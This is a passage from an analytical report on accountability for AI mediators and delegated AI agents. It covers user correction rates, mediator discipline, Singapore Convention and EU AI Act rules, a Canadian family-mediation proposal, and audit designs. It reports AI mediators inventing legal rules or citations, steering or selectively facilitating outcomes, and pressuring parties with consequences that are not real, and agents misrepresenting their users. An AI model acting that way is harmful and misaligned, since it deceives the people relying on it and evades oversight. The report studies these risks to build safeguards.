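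The researchers conclude that a statement cannot be both representative and specific. The evidence is mixed, because one judge preferred the specific statements to the baseline in 26% of clear verdicts and the other did in 87%. Nobody asked the users which statements represented them.

The safeguard against misrepresentation was that users could correct their agents, but they rarely did. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. When someone corrected their notes, the change affected future discussions but not the opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere, so users with more active agents have more old mistakes to find and fix by hand.

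### Can delegation count as self-determination?

Delegation is compatible with self-determination in principle. A company sends someone with authority to settle to a mediation, and a homeowner in a dispute over a roof can let a lawyer do the talking. But the homeowner knows which dispute the lawyer is handling, limits what the lawyer can offer, and decides whether to sign. Habermolt's users choose freely, since they opt to have an agent and can overrule it, but their choice is often uninformed because they may not even know which discussions the agent has joined. They are like a homeowner whose lawyer settled the roof dispute based on a conversation about the homeowner's general attitude to money.

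The low rate of corrections does not show that users approved. Some of the other 83 may have read their agent's opinions and been satisfied, while others may never have looked. Under a mediator's standard, a user's silence does not count as consent to a text the user may not have seen.

Using a Habermolt agent differs from electing a politician, even though voters also hand over decisions and seldom check how their representatives vote. A representative acts openly under their own name, and nobody describes a vote in parliament as the personal opinion of each constituent. Opponents and journalists also have reasons to expose a bad record. A Habermolt agent contributes an opinion in the user's place, and usually only the user could tell that it is wrong.

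Delegation also removes one of the main reasons to deliberate, the chance that people will change their minds when they hear from others. Low and colleagues recognise that the agents do most of the deliberating, and that a user might still learn something by reading the winning statement. The site cannot distinguish users who edit an opinion because they changed their minds from those who are correcting the agent's mistake. The researchers suggest asking users why they made the edit, and this question would be easy to add.

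A stricter design would treat everything an agent writes as a draft until its user approves it, at least when a public body intends to use the result. This would meet the mediator's standard much better, but participation would again be limited to people who had time to read and think, which is the limit Habermolt was meant to overcome. Low and colleagues warn that agents who misrepresent their users could distort decisions while making participation look broad. A council using such a system should therefore report separately how many agents contributed and how many people read and approved what their agents submitted, and should describe only those people as having taken part.

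## Who answers when an AI mediator breaks the rules?

If an AI mediator misleads someone into a bad settlement, or a resident's AI agent submits an opinion the resident doesn't hold, that person needs a person or organisation to complain to. Authorities can discipline a human mediator or remove them from a court's list, and a judge can sometimes cancel the agreement. These remedies depend on the mediator having a reputation and a licence to lose, so they only partly work for software.

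### Discipline for human mediators

According to Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, Florida has one of the most comprehensive state codes for mediators, including a part on certification and discipline. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Florida Rules for Certified and Court-Appointed Mediators*, certification is a privilege "revocable for cause".

The Florida Supreme Court's 2016 decision *In Re Amendments to the Florida Rules for Certified and Court-Appointed Mediators* sets out how a complaint proceeds. Three members of a review board, chosen by rotation, investigate it. If they find probable cause, a panel of five board members decides the case. The chief justice or a deputy can review the result, but only to check that enough evidence supports it.

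Other states do less. Arkansas, Indiana, Michigan and Minnesota can remove a mediator from a court's panel for breaking the standards. In North Dakota, a breach can be evidence that the mediator fell below the expected standard, but does not by itself give anyone a right to sue. A party cannot use California's rules for court-connected civil mediation to sue the mediator or to challenge the settlement. Someone coerced by a mediator there would have to rely on other law, such as the contract rules on duress. Mediation Magazine concludes that the codes may be guidance "without any teeth".

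A disciplinary board could not deter a language model by threatening to withdraw its certificate, but a court could stop using the model. That would be a more powerful sanction than striking off one mediator, because it would remove the tool from every case at once. A software fault has probably also affected earlier cases. A board that disciplines a human mediator for one bad session may know nothing about the others, but an operator that finds its tool misstates pension law can search for everyone who received the same statement, and should have to tell them about the error.

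### When a court can refuse to enforce the settlement

Disciplining the mediator does not help a party who is still bound by the agreement. In *Vitakis-Valchine*, a Florida court held that a judge could cancel a settlement produced by a court-ordered mediator's misconduct. An international treaty contains a similar rule.

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation* (2019), known as the Singapore Convention, requires member states to enforce mediated settlements of cross-border commercial disputes. In August 2026 Mauritius became the 23rd state to join, according to UNCITRAL's *Mauritius ratifies the Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2026). Article 5 lists the grounds on which a court may refuse enforcement. Two of them concern the mediator, and the party resisting enforcement has to prove every element:

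- Under Article 5(1)(e), the mediator seriously breached standards that applied to the mediator or the mediation, and without that breach the party would not have entered into the settlement.
- Under Article 5(1)(f), the mediator failed to disclose circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. The failure had a "material impact or undue influence" on the party, who would not otherwise have entered into the settlement.

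Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a foreign supplier $400,000 after the mediator says that the supplier's courts never reduce a contract price, a rule the mediator made up. The buyer must show that some standard forbade this, that the breach was serious, and that the false statement was the reason for signing. The Convention does not set standards for mediators, so the buyer would need to find one in a code, a contract or national law. If the complaint is instead that the mediator secretly owned shares in the supplier, the buyer must also prove material impact or undue influence. This requirement seems to add little, because a failure to disclose that made someone sign has already had a material impact.

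The causal test fits steering less well, because a biased mediator may be more likely to change the terms of a deal than to determine whether there is one. If the buyer would have settled anyway, but for $360,000 instead, it is unclear whether the buyer would "not have entered into the settlement agreement". Those words are better read as referring to the agreement the party actually signed. Otherwise the test would not cover a mediator who shifted money between parties who were always going to settle, whatever the amount.

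Neither ground has an equivalent in the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing arbitrators' awards, as the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Refusal Grounds in the UN Convention on International Settlement Agreements* (2020) points out. Critics say the grounds are ill-suited to a voluntary process and invite further litigation. Köhler's *Blaming the middleman?* (2023) defends them as indispensable to the legitimacy of the settlements courts enforce. This defence is stronger for AI mediators, because a company that sells them has no licence to lose and may not fear discipline.

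But the Convention excludes consumer, family, inheritance and employment disputes, so it would not help the homeowner with the leaking roof, the seller of the jersey or a divorcing spouse.

### Who is the mediator when software does the work?

The Convention defines a mediator as a "third person or persons" without authority to impose a solution. Software is not a legal person, so a court might decide that a process run entirely by AI was not mediation and refuse to enforce the result under the Convention. The court might instead treat the organisation behind the software as the mediator. Article 4 makes the second reading workable, because a party can use an attestation from the institution that administered the mediation to prove that it took place. An institution that had signed an attestation would find it hard to deny responsibility later.

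Whoever builds the mediation product should answer for faults that recur across cases, such as a tendency to favour sellers, because they choose the model's instructions, test the system and release updates. Blaming the model would leave the injured party with nobody to claim from. Blaming "the developer" is more sensible, but there may be more than one. In the jersey experiment, OpenAI had trained the model, and Hale and Gratch wrote the instructions that told it to act on unreasonable demands.

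The convenor is the court, council or marketplace that commissions the process. It selects the tool, sets the question, and decides what happens to people who refuse to settle. A human supervisor, if there is one, can stop a threat or correct a false statement. But a supervisor watching twenty chats will miss much of what happens in each, and can't spot a slant that appears only across hundreds of sessions. Making the supervisor answer for everything would blame the person with the least control.

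The fairest arrangement is for the injured person to complain to the convenor, which would provide the remedy and then recover the cost from the developer if the product was at fault. Participants know who invited them, but they cannot be expected to work out whether a false statement came from the training, the instructions or a loaded question. A small council might not be able to afford the risk without insurance. *AI and Mediation* (McLaughlin, 2026), a UNCITRAL presentation on AI tools and their regulation, includes clearer rules on liability and professional insurance among the options for regulators.

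A human mediator who uses AI should remain responsible for the result. Morga Bello (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an April 2026 Quebec judgment that annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had delegated the reasoning to AI. Every legal citation in the award was fabricated. The losing side can check an arbitrator's written decision, but a mediator who repeats an invented case in caucus may leave no record of it.

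McLaughlin raises a harder case, in which AI generates the structure of a settlement and the mediator presents it without material changes. He asks whether this is preparation or intervention. The mediator should be responsible either way, because a mediator who presents terms to the parties has adopted them.

### The "fourth party"

Online dispute resolution is the use of the internet and other technology to settle disputes. In a 2001 book on the subject, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the technology a "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the mediator. The technology can influence a settlement even when no one argues for a particular outcome. For example, if a complaint form offers only "refund" or "replacement", few buyers will ask for an apology, though one might have ended the dispute.

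The idea is useful because it draws attention to influence that people overlook when they treat technology as a neutral channel. It is less useful for assigning blame, because technology cannot owe anyone compensation. Katsh and Rifkin were also thinking mainly of technology that assists a human mediator, whereas an AI mediator does the third party's job as well. Arno Lodder, a law professor, later added a "fifth party", the provider of the technology, which at least gives a complainant someone to pursue.

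Online dispute resolution also has its own standards. The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) published a joint version in 2022, which requires services to be accessible, accountable, competent, confidential, equal, fair and impartial, legal, secure and transparent. Accountability includes making platforms auditable, giving users access to the audit, and having people oversee how AI contributed to an outcome.

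These standards suit AI mediators better than a code for individuals does, because they apply to the system and whoever provides it. But they are voluntary and brief, and they do not specify how much steering is too much or what compensation a misled party should receive.

### Does the EU AI Act cover these tools?

The AI Act puts stricter duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, those systems include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used "in similar ways" in alternative dispute resolution.

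The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count mediation as alternative dispute resolution but in practice exclude most of it from the high-risk category. A system is high-risk only if its purpose is to help with the facts and the law and the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. In the Commission's view, a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation has no such effects. A settlement can have them if the parties get a court or other authority to make it enforceable. An outcome that binds only one side also counts, though the details depend on national law.

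Point 8(b) covers AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. Deliberation tools mostly fall outside it, because the Commission excludes systems whose influence is unintentional.

| Use in the EU | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator in the jersey dispute | No | The result is a voluntary agreement, and the system does not apply the law |
| AI that applies family law and drafts settlements for courts to make enforceable | Yes | It applies the law, and the result has legal effects |
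| AI that helps an arbitrator apply the law | Yes | Arbitrators' awards bind the parties |
| Habermas Machine in a citizens' assembly | No | Nobody intends it to influence an election or referendum |
| Chatbot built to persuade voters in a local referendum | Yes | Influencing votes is its purpose |

Separating voluntary agreements from legal effects is a poor way to judge risk, because a mediated settlement is often an enforceable contract even without a court's approval, and a false statement can lead someone to sign away $9,000. The rule on elections depends on what the provider intends, so it would not cover the accidental steering suspected in the charity experiment.

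These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The Commission's guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and would not bind courts. Under the draft, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, adding a human to the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

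Consumers may get more help from the 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer disputes. The European Commission notes that these require dispute-resolution bodies to tell the parties about automated decision-making and let them request a human review of the outcome. The requirements cover any automation, whether simple software or AI, that affects whether a body takes a case or how the case ends. The directive takes effect through each country's own legislation. A marketplace that mediates its own customers' complaints may not count as a dispute-resolution body. The separate duty in Article 50 to identify an AI system already applies, but it gives a misled party no remedy.

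### A proposal for court-hosted AI mediation in Canada

In August 2026, National Magazine's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* proposed making AI mediation a standard step in family cases. More than 278,500 such cases were active in Canada's civil courts the previous year, and by some counts up to 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. The article argues that most couples need structure and information more than a judge, and that mediators' time is in short supply.

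Each spouse would complete a sworn statement alone, including questions about safety. The system would record what they agreed on. For each remaining issue, it would explain the law and show both spouses the same estimate of what a court might order. It could suggest options based on similar cases, then draft a complete separation agreement. Either spouse could have a lawyer review every proposal. If the spouses failed to agree, a judge would receive a record of what they had settled and what remained. Urgent cases would go straight to a judge.

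Parts of this already exist. An Australian tool, amica, has helped more than 17,000 couples with property and parenting since 2020. The Netherlands had the closest thing to a full system, but that system closed when it lost public support and had to fund itself.

The article proposes several safeguards:

- A human supervisor would watch for trouble, and the mediation would stop whenever a party signalled a safety concern.
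- Public audits for bias would break results down by gender, income and region.
- A court-administered trust would hold the data in Canada, and contractors would never handle a party's file.
- Indigenous governments would help design the system before launch, and staff would assist people who cannot manage it alone.

Domestic abuse raises the most serious objection, as the article acknowledges. A frightened spouse may not signal anything, especially if the other spouse controls their phone. The article concedes that professionals miss coercive control and that no checklist reliably catches it. A stop rule is still worth having, but it puts much of the burden on the person least able to speak up. The proposal also does not specify how many cases one supervisor would watch.

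The legal information might be wrong. A system restricted to a verified collection of statutes and cases could not invent a case, the article argues, but it could still misread a real one. McLaughlin cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools built for legal research, which sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had held. Newer systems probably do better, but a court would need to measure the error rate before launch. Showing both spouses the same estimate removes an unfair advantage, but the estimate may still be wrong, and people will find it hard to reject one that comes from the court.

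In the handover, the judge would also learn more than a mediator may report, including which points the spouses had agreed on. A spouse may have given up a share of the house only in return for part of a pension. If the pension talks fail and the system has "locked in" the house, that spouse loses the share and gets nothing in return. Every partial agreement should therefore lapse unless both spouses confirm that it stands alone.

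The service would be free, paid for "out of the court time it saves". The Dutch failure is a good reason for public funding, but this arrangement would give the operator a financial interest in settlements, because couples who settle use less court time. Standard I.B warns mediators about this kind of motive, so a fixed budget would be safer.

Professional bodies in Ontario have been more cautious about AI in general. ADRIO's *AI Divorce* warns that false answers could unfairly influence spouses, and AFCC-O's *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist* recommends AI for tasks such as intake, scheduling and first drafts. The proposal's best argument is that some couples cannot get a human mediator, a problem neither paper has to address. The proposal includes a supervisor and public audits, but no process for a misled spouse to complain. A voluntary pilot would be a reasonable next step if it had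 an independent complaints office.

### What an audit could test

An auditor's most direct test is to compare outcomes with and without the AI facilitator, assigning groups at random. This is expensive because steering can be small. For a yes-or-no decision, the number of groups needed in each condition is roughly:

groups = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of groups that choose "yes" with and without the facilitator. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% takes about 55 groups per condition, close to the size of the jersey experiment. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 groups per condition, or 3,850 people in total with groups of five. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 groups per condition, or 15,600 people in total.

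No council could run the larger tests alone, so developers should pay for them and an independent body should publish the results. McLaughlin compares such published results to a food label. The Canadian courts could run a cheaper test by introducing the system at some courthouses before others, in random order, and comparing settlements. Neither method can establish whether a shift was undue, and an average can hide the fact that the tool pushed people in opposite directions.

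Rerunning a session with another model costs far less. For a group statement, the auditor gives several models the same opinions and compares the results. Each model should run many times, because its output also varies by chance. If one model keeps omitting the objection that parents would influence young voters, the auditor has reason to investigate. Live conversations are harder to rerun because people would have replied differently to a different message. The auditor can therefore fairly compare only the next message at each point. This test misses biases that all the models share, and it cannot measure the effect on people.

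Logs could reveal selective facilitation like that of Paul and Hazel's mediator. A useful log records every message, the software's version and instructions, and each intervention the software considered but did not make. An auditor could then count the follow-up questions about each party's plan.

Storing logs is cheap, but reading them takes skilled people many hours, and the logs contain what people said in confidence. A mediator that deleted its data as quickly as MAIA does would protect those confidences but leave almost nothing to audit. An independent body could hold encrypted logs for a fixed period and open them only for a complaint or an agreed random check. Even a complete log records only what the software did, so it cannot prove that a party would have decided differently if the software had followed the rules.

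An auditor should also check that people can end the process without an agreement. Adding "none of these" to a ballot or an exit button to a chat takes almost no programming, though the organiser must accept that some sessions will produce no result. If few people use the option, they may have been satisfied or may have felt unable to refuse, so the auditor needs more than a usage count. A better test is to hire mystery shoppers to play parties for whom every available deal is worse than leaving. The auditor then records whether the tool tells them they can go, how many more proposals it makes after they decline, and whether it warns them of consequences that aren't real. A tool that fails this test is not ready for real users, and even one that passes could be too insistent for them, because actors with nothing at stake will find it easier to leave than a tired parent would.
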